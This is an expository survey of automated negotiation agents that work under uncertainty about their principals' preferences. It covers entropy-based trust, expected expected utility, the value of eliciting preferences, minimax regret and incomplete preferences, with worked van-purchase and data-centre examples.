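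The agent decides what information to look for by how much it would reduce entropy. This measure is easy to calculate but ignores how much money is at stake. Learning which half of the possible range contains the buyer's top price reduces entropy by the same amount whether the range is $4 or $4,000 wide. By contrast, the expected-utility calculation for the used van showed that the firm should pay a mechanic at most $200.

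Sierra and Debenham (2008), in *Information-based Deliberation*, accept that information can have this sort of practical value, but say an agent can calculate it only if it knows which future decisions the information will affect. They imagine a negotiator who wins a contract by revealing that the company plans to close its office in Girona. Nobody can tell how much that disclosure will harm the company without knowing how the other side will use it. Even without knowing this, the agent can use an entropy measure to track how much each side has revealed.

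They accept that an agent that knows its preferences can maximise utility, and they expect this to be possible for simple preferences such as paying less. They doubt that it extends to complicated choices. Faced with fifty cameras that differ in maker, features, price and age, they suggest, an intelligent person may be unable to rank them with confidence or even to give a meaningful probability distribution over rankings. They would instead ask how certain the agent is that a particular contract is a good one to sign, which they say is easy to estimate.

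The fifty cameras are a good example of incomplete preferences. Someone who can't rank them all may well be able to say that three would do. That may be enough for an agent to accept or refuse a single camera. But if several are acceptable, the agent has to choose between them or decide how much more to pay for one, and the person's inability to compare them becomes a problem again. Sierra and Debenham also don't test the claim that people can easily say whether a deal is acceptable.

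Some later designs allow behaviour that no expected-utility maximiser would show. In *Agent-Based Negotiation in Uncertain Environments*, Debenham and Sierra treat separately the probability that a contract leads to each outcome and the probability that the outcome would be acceptable. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding the results gives an ordinary expectation. But they also permit a rule that rejects any contract with a significant probability of catastrophe, whatever its other merits. Such a rule can violate the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory.

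The same design brings back the difficulties of defining a utility function when the agent has to combine three probabilities: that an outcome meets its need, that it is fair by market standards, and that it is acceptable on subjective grounds. A cautious agent can require each probability to pass its own threshold. Another agent might let a high probability make up for a low one, by raising each to a power chosen by the designer and multiplying the results. These powers serve the same purpose as the weights in a utility function, and Debenham and Sierra describe the choice of how to combine the three probabilities as strictly subjective.

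### Agents that aim to play fair

Debenham and Simoff also say that an agent may have less selfish aims than maximising utility, such as playing fair. Debenham applies this idea in a strategy where the agent tries to give its opponent as much information as it has received. Suppose a buyer has offered $1 for an item, the seller has asked $10, and each has refused the other's price. The seller then comes down to $9, which gives the buyer 0.2548 units of information by Debenham's entropy measure. An offer of $2 would give the seller 0.2559 units in return, and an offer of $3 would give 0.5136, so the buyer offers $2.

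In this case, playing fair means matching the seller's concession dollar for dollar. If both sides keep doing this, they will end up near $5.50 whatever the item is worth to either of them, and a seller who had opened at $20 would do much better. Exchanging information equally therefore needn't divide the gains equally. A utility function can also include fairness by giving a deal a higher number when the two sides' gains are closer. Wanting to play fair is a reason to choose a different utility function, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent should do without one.

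### Trust as predictability

The later work on trust concerns what happens after the parties sign, when goods may arrive late or be worse than promised. Sierra and Debenham's agent keeps a probability distribution over what an opponent will do, given what the opponent has committed to do. The agent updates this distribution after each contract and lets it decay towards ignorance when the two haven't dealt with each other for a while. It can also generalise from similar cases. In their example, a customer whose butcher sold disappointing lamb chops expects less of the butcher's chicken too.

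They propose entropy as a measure of trust, on the grounds that trusting someone means being sure of what they will do. In its simplest form,

trust = 1 − (entropy of the possible outcomes)/(highest possible entropy).

Suppose a dealer who has promised a repair might do it promptly, do it late or refuse. If the three outcomes are equally likely, trust is 0. If their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, trust is about 0.42. But a dealer who refuses 80% of the time gets the same score as one who repairs promptly 80% of the time, because both are equally predictable.

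Sierra and Debenham try to prevent this by counting only the outcomes that the agent prefers to what the contract promised. They say that someone who consistently delivers an outcome the agent doesn't prefer should have a trust of 0. But their published formula gives that person a trust of 1, because the outcomes it counts all have a probability of zero and add nothing to the entropy.

A measure in the 2008 paper by Sierra and Debenham works better. It compares what the agent expects with an ideal distribution, the best it could reasonably hope for. If the ideal is a 95% chance that the dealer honours the warranty, a dealer expected to honour it 80% of the time scores 0.91 (using natural logarithms), while one expected to honour it 20% of the time scores −0.34. To calculate these scores, the agent needs an ideal that expresses what its principal wants.

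Preferences also affect how the agent uses trust to judge a deal. Sierra and Debenham suggest calculating acceptability as a weighted sum of trust, the opponent's power and its reputation, with weights that add up to 1. They say a cautious agent might give trust the largest weight and a meek one might favour power. This is the kind of additive formula used for utility functions, and someone has to supply the weights.

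Later papers extend the model in other ways. *Trust and honour in information-based agency* (2006) adds honour, which measures the expected integrity of the arguments that agents exchange. *Building Relationships with Trust*, by Sierra and Debenham, allows for a delay between seeing what a partner did and judging its value. This would suit the van's warranty, since the firm may not know for two years whether the dealer will fulfil it. *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, by Debenham and Sierra, adds the expectation that a partner will respect confidences.

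### What has been built and tested

Most of this work consists of designs and worked examples. Debenham's 2004 paper reports that a doctoral student, Minghui Li, had implemented the agent in Java, and mentions experiments in which two agents tried to swap a mobile phone for a digital camera without cash. This would have been an interesting test, because with no price to go by, each agent has to judge what the goods are worth to its own side. But neither that paper nor the 2006 one reports how the negotiations ended or compares the agent with one that maximises utility.

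*Informed Agents* (Debenham and Simoff, 2007) describes a working prototype of an online market where people and software agents could trade, with other programs collecting news and market information for the agents. To keep the calculations manageable, the implementation assumed that each trader's preferences on each individual issue were common knowledge, and that the two sides' preferences were complementary, so that a buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one. Assuming complementary preferences is reasonable for price, but it would fail for an issue such as delivery date if both sides wanted the same day. Assuming that preferences are common knowledge brings back, in a limited form, an assumption that Robert Wilson had criticised in game theory, though the agents only have to know the direction of each preference, not its strength.

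Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues (2008) tested the trust model more formally in *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*. They built agents based on the model and ran them in the ART test-bed, a simulated market for comparing models of trust and reputation. Agents in this market appraise paintings and can buy opinions from one another, so they do better if they learn whose opinions are reliable. Harbers and colleagues concluded that information theory is suitable for modelling trust. Their result supports the part of the programme that predicts other agents' behaviour. Agents in the test-bed aim to earn money from their appraisals, so the experiments don't show whether a principal with uncertain priorities would find it easier to supply probabilities of acceptability than utilities.

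## Treating utility as a quantity with a probability distribution

Debenham and Simoff responded to uncertain priorities by setting the utility function aside. A designer can instead keep it and let the agent be unsure which function is right. The agent lists the utility functions its principal might have, gives each a probability, and works out what a deal is worth under every one. The average of these values, weighted by the probabilities, is the deal's expected expected utility:

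EEU(deal) = P(*u*₁) × *u*₁(deal) + P(*u*₂) × *u*₂(deal) + …

The word "expected" appears twice because the agent may have to average twice. If the outcome of the deal is uncertain, for example because a van may break down, the agent first averages over what might happen to the van and then over the utility functions.

Suppose a firm has to choose one of three deals for a van. Deal A is cheap and has no warranty, deal C is expensive and has a full warranty, and deal B is in between. The manager knows how often vans break down but isn't sure whether this year's budget matters more than dependable deliveries. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the utility function *u*₁, in which the budget matters more, and 0.4 to *u*₂, in which dependable deliveries matter more.

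| Deal | *u*₁ (probability 0.6) | *u*₂ (probability 0.4) | Expected expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The expected utility of A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The agent chooses A, even though A is the worst of the three deals if deliveries matter more.

### When the distribution makes no difference

An agent that has to decide now and can't learn anything more doesn't need the distribution. The last column of the table is itself a utility function, and an agent with only that column would make the same choices, including choices between gambles. For example, a coin toss between A and C is worth 0.45 under *u*₁ and 0.55 under *u*₂, which gives an expected utility of 0.49. The last column gives the same value, halfway between 0.56 and 0.42.

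*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) applies this to an agent that considers infinitely many utility functions. Because expected utility is a weighted sum, the agent only needs the average utility of each outcome. The spread around that average doesn't matter, so a deal certain to be worth 0.56 counts the same as one equally likely to be worth 0.12 or 1.

For a single decision, a distribution doesn't remove the problem Debenham and Simoff identified. The agent still acts on one number per deal, and an error in that number can still lead it to the wrong deal. At best, a manager who has considered several possibilities will arrive at a better average than one who had to name a single figure.

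### What an answer is worth

The distribution becomes useful when the agent can find out more. Suppose it can ask the manager whether the budget or deliveries should come first. If the answer is the budget, the agent will choose A and get 0.8. If the answer is deliveries, it will choose C and get 0.9. Before asking, it can expect

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84,

compared with 0.56 if it chooses without asking. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.28, and the agent should ask if the trouble of asking costs less than that. It couldn't have calculated this from the averaged function alone.

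An unreliable answer is worth less. If the manager's answer is right 80% of the time whichever function is true, the agent should still follow it, but the agent's expected utility is only 0.70. The answer is then worth 0.14, half as much as a perfectly reliable one.

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced "adaptive utility", the idea of learning about one's own utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives everyday examples. People test-drive cars because they don't already know how much they would like them, and companies give free samples because customers don't already know their own tastes. In this theory, a person's true preferences stay the same and only their beliefs about those preferences change.

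A person who will face a similar choice again may have a reason to try an option that looks worse. Suppose the firm will buy two vans, one after the other, and the manager will discover which utility function is right only by running a van under deal C. Choosing A twice gives an expected total utility of 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. Choosing C first and then the best deal gives 0.42 + 0.84 = 1.26, so the firm should start with C even though it has the lowest average.

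Houlding cites some evidence that shoppers behave a little like this. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane studied three years of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers tried unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought whatever seemed best at the time.

### Choosing the questions

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe a program that decides what to ask a person whose utilities are unknown. It calculates how much each possible question would improve the decision on average, asks the best one, updates the probability distribution over the person's utilities and repeats. It can ignore the utility of any outcome too unlikely to affect the choice.

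Boutilier points out a weakness in valuing questions one at a time. Suppose one van is certainly worth 0.6 to the firm. Another is worth 1 if the manager wants both a refrigerated compartment and a tail lift, and 0 otherwise. The agent thinks each preference has an independent 50% chance, so the second van has an expected value of 0.25. If the manager says yes to one feature, the figure rises only to 0.5, so neither question could change the decision by itself. But the chance of two yeses is 25%, and asking both questions has an expected value of

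0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70.

The two questions are worth 0.10 together, but an agent that looked only one question ahead would ask neither. Boutilier treats the whole interview as a planning problem, in which the agent chooses each question partly because it makes later questions useful. The calculations are much harder, and he had to approximate them.

### Learning the distribution from other people

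All these calculations require someone to supply a distribution. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) proposes estimating it from the utilities of other people who have faced the same decision. Medical researchers already collect such data to compare treatments.

They tested the idea on data from women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but increase the risk of miscarriage. Each outcome combined five things: which test the woman had, whether the fetus was affected, whether she lost the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus and whether she could have a successful pregnancy later. This gave 108 outcomes, or 66 after excluding the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could cover only about ten outcomes an hour, so a complete interview would have taken more than six hours.

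Of the 70 women in the study, 51 had completed an interview about 22 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller assumed that the women belonged to a few groups whose members had similar preferences, and used a program to infer the groups and which features of an outcome interacted. The best-fitting model had three groups. An agent with such a model can ask a new person a few questions, estimate the rest of their utilities from people who gave similar answers, and check any answer that looks unusual.

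A sample of 51 is small, and Chajewska and Koller don't claim to have recovered the true structure of the women's preferences. In tests on artificial data with only three features, their program needed 100 to 750 people to recover the structure of a single group whose features partly interacted, and 1,000 to 5,000 to come close with two groups. They also had to analyse the women's answers to standard gambles separately from their ratings on a visual scale, because the two methods are known to produce very different utilities. A distribution learned from other people still depends on the method used to question them.

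This approach suits negotiations that many people conduct over the same issues, such as household energy contracts. A firm negotiating an unusual supply contract probably won't find a database of comparable firms.

### The scale problem

The arbitrary units of a utility function do no harm when an agent has only one function, but they matter when it averages several. In the van example, multiplying *u*₂ by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents exactly as they were, but it changes the averages:

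| *u*₂ multiplied by | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.96 | C |

The agent can end up with any of the three deals, although the probabilities and both sets of preferences are the same throughout. A multiplier of 1.13 is enough to move the choice from A to B. The value of asking the manager changes too, from 0.28 to 0.36 when the multiplier is 1.5. (Adding a constant to *u*₂ is harmless, because it raises all three averages equally.)

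Boutilier (2003) used the axioms of decision theory to determine when averaging utility functions makes sense. Houlding explains that Boutilier treats the decision as a two-stage gamble in which chance picks first the utility function and then the outcome. The functions can share a scale if they satisfy extremum equivalence, which means that they all have the same best and worst outcomes and the same maximum and minimum utilities.

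Deals A, B and C don't satisfy this condition by themselves, since A is best under *u*₁ and worst under *u*₂. The designer can add two reference deals, one better than all three whatever the manager's priorities and one worse. For a van, $10,000 with a 24-month warranty and $14,000 with none would usually work. Reference deals are harder to find if the manager isn't sure which direction is better, for example whether the firm would rather have the van in March or June. Houlding gives the example of someone who has never eaten a banana and doesn't know whether they will prefer it to an apple.

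Agreeing on the best and worst deals isn't enough, though. The manager must also accept that the gap between them is equally important under every function. Suppose the firm's warranty is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $4,000 to the manager. The average is $2,500. But if the best deal gets 1 and the worst gets 0 under both functions, the weight on price is 0.8 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. The average weights are 0.65 on price and 0.35 on warranty, which value the warranty at

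(0.35/0.65) × $4,000 = $2,154.

If the dealer asks $2,300 for the warranty, an agent that averages the two utility functions in dollars will buy it, and an agent that first rescales each function to run from 0 to 1 will decline. The gap between the best and worst deals is $5,000 under the first function and $8,000 under the second, which values the warranty more. Rescaling makes these gaps equal, so a dollar counts for less under the second function.

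### Whether a principal can supply a common scale

Dollars are the better scale in this case if a dollar is worth the same to the firm whatever the manager thinks of warranties. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Boutilier suggests that readers worried about calibration can think of utility as expected money or something similar. That works when a principal mainly wants profit. It doesn't settle the choice between A, B and C, because the manager there is unsure how much the budget itself matters, and a dollar may be worth more under *u*₁ than under *u*₂.

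Houlding proposes a method that doesn't require the functions to share a best and worst outcome. His example is a patient choosing a treatment, who may turn out to care only about recovering quickly or to care equally about recovery and side effects. He calls these possibilities "states of mind". The best result for a patient who cares only about recovery gets 1, and the worst result for that patient gets 0. The patient then compares gambles between these two situations with the best result they could have in the other state of mind, and does the same for the worst. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.2, the second utility function runs from 0.2 to 0.7. (Houlding's printed formula starts at 0.3, which is an arithmetic slip.)

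This takes only two answers for each extra function, but the questions are strange because they ask the patient to compare being one kind of person with one result to being another kind of person with a different result. People can't choose their own priorities, so they can never face such a gamble or learn from experience that they answered it wrongly. Houlding recommends describing each state of mind in familiar terms, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food". He accepts that the task becomes harder, or impossible, when there are many possible functions.

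A common scale is therefore easiest to supply when the uncertainty is about something's monetary value. Averaging over the possible facts can often handle that kind of uncertainty anyway. When principals are unsure what they care about most, the designer often ends up choosing the scale.

### Asking questions before a negotiation

A negotiating agent's questions are harder to value than those in a medical interview, because the answer helps only if it leads to a better agreement. Learning exactly how much the firm would like a deal is useless if the dealer would never accept it. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, provide a way of taking this into account. In Baarslag's earlier work with Gerding, a question revealed the exact utility of one offer, and the agent could only negotiate over offers whose utility it knew. The newer model also works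 with partial answers. It has four inputs:

- a probability distribution for the utility of each possible deal to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- the probability that the opponent would accept each deal;
- the number of offers the agent can make before the deadline;
- the questions the agent can ask, with the possible answers to each and its cost.

The agent plans a sequence of offers and assumes that failing to agree is worth 0. To find the plan's expected expected utility, it multiplies each offer's average utility by the chance that the offer becomes the agreement, then adds the results. The third offer, for example, becomes the agreement if the opponent refuses the first two and accepts the third. The best plan makes the offers in descending order of average utility, since the agent can still make the less attractive ones if the opponent refuses the better ones.

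Deciding which offers to include is harder, because even a small negotiation has too many possible sequences to check. Baarslag and Kaisers prove that the agent can find the best plan by repeatedly adding the offer that most improves the plan.

To value a question, the agent finds the best plan after each possible answer, averages the values of these plans, and subtracts the value of its current plan. It then asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. When no question is worth its cost, the agent stops asking and starts to negotiate.

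Baarslag and Kaisers illustrate this with Alice, whose agent trades energy with a neighbour. The agent can offer part of her battery's capacity now, or some energy in 15 minutes. Suppose the battery deal is worth 0.7 to her and the neighbour would accept it with probability 0.8. The later deal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, and the neighbour would accept it with probability 0.5. Its average utility is 0.75, so the agent plans to offer it first, with an expected result of

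0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.655.

The agent could ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the deal's average utility rises to 0.875 and the agent keeps its plan. If she says no, the average falls to 0.625 and the agent should offer the battery first. Asking raises the expected result by 0.015, to 0.670. If the battery deal were worth only 0.6, neither answer would change the order of the offers, so asking would gain nothing.

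### How well the questions worked

Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent in Genius, a program that simulates negotiations, using three scenarios from a 2012 competition. One was a pure conflict of interests, and the other two left room for both sides to gain. The agent began with no information about which deals its user preferred and could make up to ten offers. It could ask whether the utility of any particular deal was above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Every question had the same cost, which the researchers varied between experiments.

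The experiments compared the new agent with an agent that asked nothing, an agent that knew the user's utilities perfectly, and several agents that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to reduce entropy. All of them used the same method to make offers, so any differences came from the questions. On average, the new agent did better than the entropy agents however much utility was deducted for each question. It also did significantly better than the agent that asked nothing as long as the deduction was less than 6% of the highest possible utility. With no deduction, it came close to the agent with perfect knowledge, and when the deduction was very large, it stopped asking.

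This supports the earlier criticism of Debenham and Simoff's agent, which also chooses questions by how much the answers would reduce entropy. But the entropy agents had to ask a fixed number of questions regardless of cost, so some of their disadvantage probably came from being unable to stop early.

The experiments made the agent's job easier than it would be in practice. The opponent made no offers, and the agent knew the correct probability that the opponent would accept each deal. The simulated users had definite utilities and always answered truthfully, whereas real people's answers vary with the wording of the question. A real user would also have to understand what it means for a deal to be worth more than 0.7.

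The stopping rule needs the cost of a question in the same units as utility, so someone has to decide how much better a deal must be to justify a minute of the manager's time. Baarslag and Kaisers leave measuring this cost to future work. Their proof covers only the choice of a single question. An agent that asks several in a row could miss a useful combination of questions, the problem Boutilier criticized, although the agent performed well when the researchers let it ask several.

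### Letting principals state their doubt

Lang, Schryen and Fink (2011), in *Automated Negotiations Under Uncertain Preferences*, also start from the principal's uncertainty. They argue that people use rules of thumb to work out their preferences, so the information they give an agent is uncertain. They add that research on negotiating agents has paid too little attention to this uncertainty. Their research agenda draws on fuzzy set theory, which would let a principal state both a value and their doubt about it.

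In fuzzy set theory, a number can belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. A manager might say that the warranty is worth about $2,000, and certainly between $1,000 and $3,500. Then $2,000 belongs fully to the set of reasonable values, $1,500 and $2,750 belong to degree 0.5, and $1,000 and $3,500 don't belong at all. This description is closer to how people talk than a probability distribution is, and the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

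The agent still needs a rule for turning the range into a decision. One common rule takes the centre of gravity of the triangle formed by the three figures, which is their average:

($1,000 + $2,000 + $3,500)/3 = $2,167.

An agent that used only this figure would again reduce the manager's doubt to a single number, and could not tell when to check with the manager. Lang and colleagues' preliminary simulations compare auctions with repeated bargaining, but do not test whether people can describe their doubt accurately.

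### Doubt about the distribution itself

A manager who can't say what a warranty is worth may find it just as hard to say how likely each possible value is. In the example with deals A, B and C, the probability of 0.6 seems to need its own justification. If the manager puts a probability distribution on that number too, they may also be unsure about the new distribution.

For a single decision, extra layers of probability make no difference. If the manager thinks the probability of *u*₁ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the average is 0.6, so the agent chooses A as before. Houlding compares adaptive utility to a standard statistical technique that gives an uncertain probability its own distribution.

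The probability also doesn't have to be exact. The agent should choose A if the probability of *u*₁ is above 0.57, C if it is below 0.43, and B in between. If a manager is sure that the probability is at least 0.65, the agent can choose A without a more precise estimate. The original figure of 0.6 is close to the boundary, but a small mistake there loses little expected utility. For example, if the correct probability is 0.5, choosing A instead of B loses 0.05.

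Some people may reasonably refuse to average over their uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities* (Nau, 2001) describes a decision maker who follows the independence axiom only among events that are uncertain to a similar degree. Such a person could treat a well-founded probability of 0.6 differently from a guess of 0.6. A manager who distrusts the guess might prefer B, which is worth at least 0.5 under both functions, to A, which could be worth only 0.2. Expected expected utility can't represent this reason for caution, so a rule that doesn't use probabilities may suit the manager better.

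A wrong distribution does the most harm when it makes the agent too confident to ask questions. If the agent gives *u*₁ a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6, it calculates that asking the manager is worth only 0.035. If asking lowers utility by 0.05, the agent won't ask, even though the answer is worth 0.28, and so it never discovers its mistake. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking each new person a few redundant questions to check that the person fits the model. A designer could do the same in a negotiation by having the agent ask some questions even when it calculates that they aren't worth asking.

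## Treating utility as a set of possible functions

A manager who distrusts the probability attached to each utility function can leave the probabilities out. The agent then keeps a set of functions that might describe the manager's preferences, and ranks one deal above another only if every function in the set does. A set also suits a manager with incomplete preferences, because it can leave two deals unranked, which a single function can't do.

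### Gaps in a preference

A preference between two deals is incomplete if the principal prefers neither and doesn't find them equally good. Philosophers use the name "small-improvement argument" for the earlier test, in which a manager still can't choose after one deal becomes $50 cheaper. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, traces it to works by de Sousa in 1974 and by Raz and Sinnott-Armstrong in 1985.

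Philosophers disagree about what the test detects. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that it can't distinguish incomparable deals from deals for which "better than" is vague. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two such options, like careers in accounting and skydiving, can be comparable without one being better, worse or equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". One number per deal can't represent any of these cases, so a designer doesn't have to settle the question.

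It matters more whether the manager has a complete preference that nobody has found yet. If so, the set is a list of candidates, and good questions will shorten it until one function is left. If the manager's preference has a gap, the set already describes that preference accurately.

A single choice can't tell these cases apart, because people who have to choose will choose something. *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that a pattern of choices may at least separate indifference from indecision. Another approach is to let people defer choosing, as in an experiment reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Some participants departed from the standard model of rational choice by deferring rather than by choosing inconsistently, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better. An agent that lets its principal defer can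 therefore learn something that a forced choice would hide.

### From one function to a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to compare some alternatives. They thought a theory without the completeness axiom was possible, with utility as a list of numbers instead of a single number, but they didn't develop it.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, took up the problem. He found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for how people ought to choose. His theory uses a single function that works in one direction. If the manager prefers X to Y, then X gets the higher number, but a higher number for X doesn't imply that the manager prefers it. (Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which needed stronger conditions.)

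Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, provided a representation that works in both directions. They kept transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and proved that preferences over lotteries meet these conditions exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every utility function *u* in the set *U*.

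The proof covers any finite list of deals and many infinite ones. The set is also essentially unique, because any two sets that represent the same preferences differ only by rescaling the functions, adding constants and averaging them.

In the last section's example, deals A, B and C are worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 if the budget matters more (*u*₁), and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 if dependable deliveries matter more (*u*₂). No deal beats another under both functions, so the agent can't rank the deals or rule any of them out. It can still rank some gambles. A manager with this set of functions would prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, because the toss is worth only 0.45 under *u*₁ and 0.55 under *u*₂.

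The agent's earlier averages form a function of Aumann's kind. Maximising such a function never selects a deal the manager considers worse than another available one. But the averages also rank A above B, a preference the manager doesn't have. Nobody could tell from the three numbers which comparisons came from the manager. Dubra and colleagues point out that this loss of information is the main drawback of using one function.

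A set also avoids the scale problem, because multiplying *u*₂ by a positive number has no effect on which deals are better under *u*₂.

Dubra and colleagues note that a decision maker may be a group whose members have different objectives, in which case the set can contain each member's utility function. If the firm's accountant has *u*₁ and its dispatcher has *u*₂, the firm prefers one deal to another only when both would accept that ranking.

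### Choosing by regret

An agent that has to buy a van must still choose when none of the three is ruled out. One way to choose without probabilities is minimax regret. A deal's regret under a given function is how far its utility falls short of that of the best deal available. The agent finds each deal's largest regret across the possible functions and picks the deal whose largest regret is smallest.

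| Deal | Regret under *u*₁ | Regret under *u*₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Minimax regret chooses B, while averaging chose A, because minimax regret minimises the largest regret and averaging minimises the average regret. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average regret is 0.28 for A and 0.30 for B.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it still compares a loss under *u*₁ with a loss under *u*₂, so the functions must share a scale. In this example, it is less sensitive to the scale than averaging, which switched from A to B when *u*₂ was multiplied by 1.13. Minimax regret selects B for any multiplier between about 0.43 and 2.33.

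Minimax regret is meant for cases where nobody can justify a probability. Critics object that it is too cautious. If the manager were 99% sure that the budget mattered more, A would have an expected utility of 0.79 and B 0.50, yet the rule would still choose B. A manager with that much confidence should give the agent the probability, so that it can compare expected utilities instead.

Even then, the least plausible functions in the set can determine which deal the rule picks. Suppose the manager is sure only that a 24-month warranty is worth between $1,000 and $3,500, and that a 12-month warranty is worth 70% as much. Compared with paying $12,500 for 12 months, paying $13,000 for 24 months would be $200 worse if the longer warranty is worth $1,000 and $550 better if it is worth $3,500. The rule therefore picks the 24-month deal. If the manager had put the upper limit at $2,300, the firm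 could lose at most $190 by taking the shorter warranty, and the rule would pick that instead. The manager no longer has to supply a probability, but the choice now depends heavily on the exact ends of the range.

A deal's regret also depends on which other deals are available. Suppose the dealer offers B and a new deal, D, which is worth 0.75 under *u*₁ and 0.4 under *u*₂. The largest regret is 0.25 for B and 0.20 for D, so the agent chooses D. If the dealer adds C, the best available utility under *u*₂ rises to 0.9. The largest regret becomes 0.30 for B and 0.50 for D, so the agent switches to B. A dealer who preferred to sell B could add C to cause this switch.

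Switching from D to B is defensible because, once C is available, choosing B guards against a larger loss. That is reasonable when circumstances determine the options. In a negotiation the other party partly controls them, so a designer should at least calculate regret over a fixed list of deals, such as those the opponent would plausibly accept, rather than over whichever deals are currently on offer.

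### Bargaining over computing power

Minimax regret is more useful when the agent can ask questions until the largest regret is small. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2003) describes a negotiation of this kind between programs in a data centre. A provisioner divides computing resources among several workload managers, which serve different groups of customers. A workload manager's utility for a share of the resources is the highest expected revenue it can earn with that share. The provisioner's goal is to maximise total revenue.

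Each workload manager could in principle send the provisioner its whole utility function. But computing even one point may require a long optimisation or simulation, and the function changes as customer demand changes. The provisioner therefore asks only for the utility of particular resource shares. It assumes that extra resources never reduce revenue, so the utility between two known points must be at least the lower value and at most the higher one.

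For example, suppose two workload managers have given these answers, in thousands of dollars:

| Share of resources | Manager 1 | Manager 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 60 | 30 |
| All | 70 | 80 |

An even split earns 60 + 30 = 90. But Manager 1 might earn almost as much with slightly less than half, and Manager 2 might earn 80 with slightly more than half. In the most extreme case, a 49–51 split would earn 60 + 80 = 140, so the even split has a maximum regret of 50, which is lower than that of any other split.

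To choose its next questions, the provisioner looks at the best split so far and the rival split that causes its maximum regret. Each workload manager's shares under these two splits fall in one or two intervals between known answers, and the provisioner asks about the midpoint of the more uncertain interval. Here, it would ask Manager 1 about a 25% share and Manager 2 about 75%. If the answers are 10 and 40, a 49–51 split can earn at most 60 + 40 = 100, and no other split can earn more. The two answers thus cut the maximum regret of the even split from 50 to 10.

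Boutilier and colleagues simulated the method with three and four workload managers. In the sample runs they report, regret fell by about the same percentage with each round of questions. It fell much more slowly when the provisioner asked about random shares or kept halving every interval. It also fell more slowly with four workload managers than with three, and the calculations became too slow with more than four managers and more than 15 questions each.

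They also proved that, in the worst case, no finite number of questions brings the maximum regret below half of the largest revenue that any one workload manager could earn. This can happen when a workload manager earns nothing below some critical share and its full revenue above it, because the provisioner may never locate that share exactly.

The data centre avoids most of the difficulties that arise with people. The workload managers all belong to one organisation, so they have no reason to lie and can measure utility in the same currency. The amount of computing power fixes the possible splits, so nobody can add a decoy. Each workload manager has a definite utility for every share, even if calculating it takes a lot of computation.

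People sometimes give wrong answers, which is a serious problem for this approach. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticize several minimax regret methods because they can't handle inaccurate or contradictory feedback. One wrong answer removes the correct function from the set, and the agent then calculates a small maximum regret that its actual regret can exceed. An agent that uses probabilities can lower the correct function's probability after a wrong answer and raise it again later.

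### Whether gaps can be exploited

If a principal's preferences really are incomplete, some deals will remain unranked even after questioning, and the agent may have to bargain despite these gaps. A common objection is that an opponent could exploit them.

Suppose the dealer has offered the firm a van for $12,450 with a 12-month warranty, and the firm's agent has provisionally accepted. The dealer then proposes $13,000 with 24 months. The manager can't compare the two deals, so the agent has no reason to refuse and agrees. Next the dealer proposes $12,500 with 12 months. The manager can't compare that with the 24-month deal either, and the agent agrees again. The firm now pays $50 more than in the first deal for the same van and warranty. Each step was consistent with the manager's preferences, but the manager clearly prefers the first deal to the last.

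An agent with a single utility function would make both swaps only if the function assigned all three deals the same value, which is impossible if the agent prefers lower prices. This is the best practical argument for completing the principal's preferences, even arbitrarily.

The agent could refuse to exchange its current deal for one that the manager doesn't prefer. This stops the dealer's trick, but it makes the first acceptable deal very hard to replace. The agent would also reject a 24-month deal that could have led, two steps later, to 12 months for $12,300.

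Under a less restrictive rule, the agent remembers the deals it has given up. It may swap between deals that the manager can't compare, but it won't accept a deal that is worse than one it has already given up. If it has given up a deal with a 12-month warranty and a price of $12,450, it refuses the same deal at $12,500 and keeps the one with the 24-month warranty. The dealer gains nothing, and the manager doesn't have to fill the gaps in their preferences.

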